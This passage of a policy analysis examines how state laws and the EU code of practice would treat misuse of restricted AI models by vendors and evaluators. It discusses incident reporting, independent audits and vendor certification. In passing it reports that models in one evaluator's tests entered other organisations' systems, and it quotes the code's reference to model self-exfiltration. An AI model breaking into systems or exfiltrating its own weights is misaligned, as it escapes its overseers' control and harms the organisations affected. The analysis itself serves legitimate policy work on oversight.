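The state laws could still affect vendor access through the frameworks that large developers must publish. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to check which models each evaluator's account could open, breaking that promise could be a violation even if nobody was hurt. But the law only requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, so a developer can leave evaluators' accounts out of it.

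According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois will add an annual independent audit of compliance from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules guard against some of what Delve's accusers allege, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's framework and transparency rules, so may never look at a vendor's login accounts if the framework doesn't mention them.

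### The Mythos case under the EU code

The EU code doesn't require an injury, but its wording fits the Mythos case poorly. It gives a developer five days to report if its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". In April, the security failure came first and led to the use of the model. The break-ins during Irregular's tests fit much better, because the models themselves entered other organisations' systems.

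It is also uncertain how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but the draft does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

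Another requirement in the code may have obliged Anthropic to tell the AI Office. Developers must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and update that explanation if events seriously undermine it. The code lists limiting access to vetted users as a way to reduce risk. If Anthropic's explanation for Mythos relied on this, two weeks of use by unvetted people would be a good reason to revise it. However, the explanation is due only when a developer places a model on the EU market. On 17 April Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available there, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. The Commission's view was that the code's signatories, including Anthropic, still had to assess risks from services they did not offer in Europe.

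The AI Office could not have enforced any of this in April because its powers began on 2 August (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). It started with a team of 36 (TNW, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

### The vendor's silence

None of the four regimes requires a vendor to tell anyone that somebody has misused its access to a lab's model. Members of the public, presumably including vendors, may report incidents to the state offices, and developers who sign the EU code must tell third parties about the available reporting channels. But a developer's deadline starts only when it learns of the incident. If a vendor waits three weeks to tell a lab, the lab's 72-hour deadline starts running three weeks late, so the contract has to require faster notice.

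The public might not learn of a reported incident either. CalMatters (2025) notes that people can't obtain California's incident reports through public records requests. The state will publish an annual summary from 2027, but by law it must be anonymised.

### Stricter duties for vendors and their cost

The main argument for regulating vendors directly is that one vendor often serves several labs, while each contract protects only the lab that signed it. A law could require any company with access to a restricted or unreleased model to warn every affected developer within a day of suspecting misuse. Labs would then not have to rely on one another's announcements, as they partly did after Irregular's tests. The law could also protect vendors' staff who report problems. California's new whistleblower rules cover employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but probably not a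 vendor's contractor who sees a colleague sharing an account.

The main objection is the burden of certification, which falls hardest on small firms. Delve claims in its marketing that certification usually takes over 100 hours of work and six months of waiting, though it sells a faster alternative and so has reason to exaggerate. If 100 hours a year is about right, certification would take 1% of a five-person evaluator's working time and 0.01% of a 500-person supplier's. The waiting could be worse, because a lab may want its new model tested within weeks. Pressure to get certified quickly also creates demand for auditors who don't look closely.

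To avoid overburdening startups, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed applying SB 53's main duties only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and the final law set the threshold at $500 million. A similar exemption for small vendors would work badly because even a two-person evaluator may have an account with access to a lab's most dangerous model. It would make more sense to base vendors' duties on what they can access. The law could place light duties on a supplier that sees only anonymous answers and strict ones on an evaluator with access to an unfiltered model.

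Strict requirements can also threaten evaluators' independence, because a lab could set a security standard that its critics can't afford to meet. The EU code offers some protection. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing certain outside evaluators, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The code also requires developers to give these evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, so it increases the number of sensitive accounts as well as regulating them.

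A lab can avoid much of the conflict by giving small evaluators a secure workspace at its own expense, so they don't have to build and certify their own. A duty to warn the lab would still be worth adding, because it puts almost no burden on a vendor until something goes wrong.

For developers, the most useful change would be to restore the requirement in New York's 2025 text that they report unauthorized use of a restricted model. That text required a report only if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would answer labs' objection that they might have to report every borrowed login. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the Discord group's access met that standard, but would not necessarily have had to report it.
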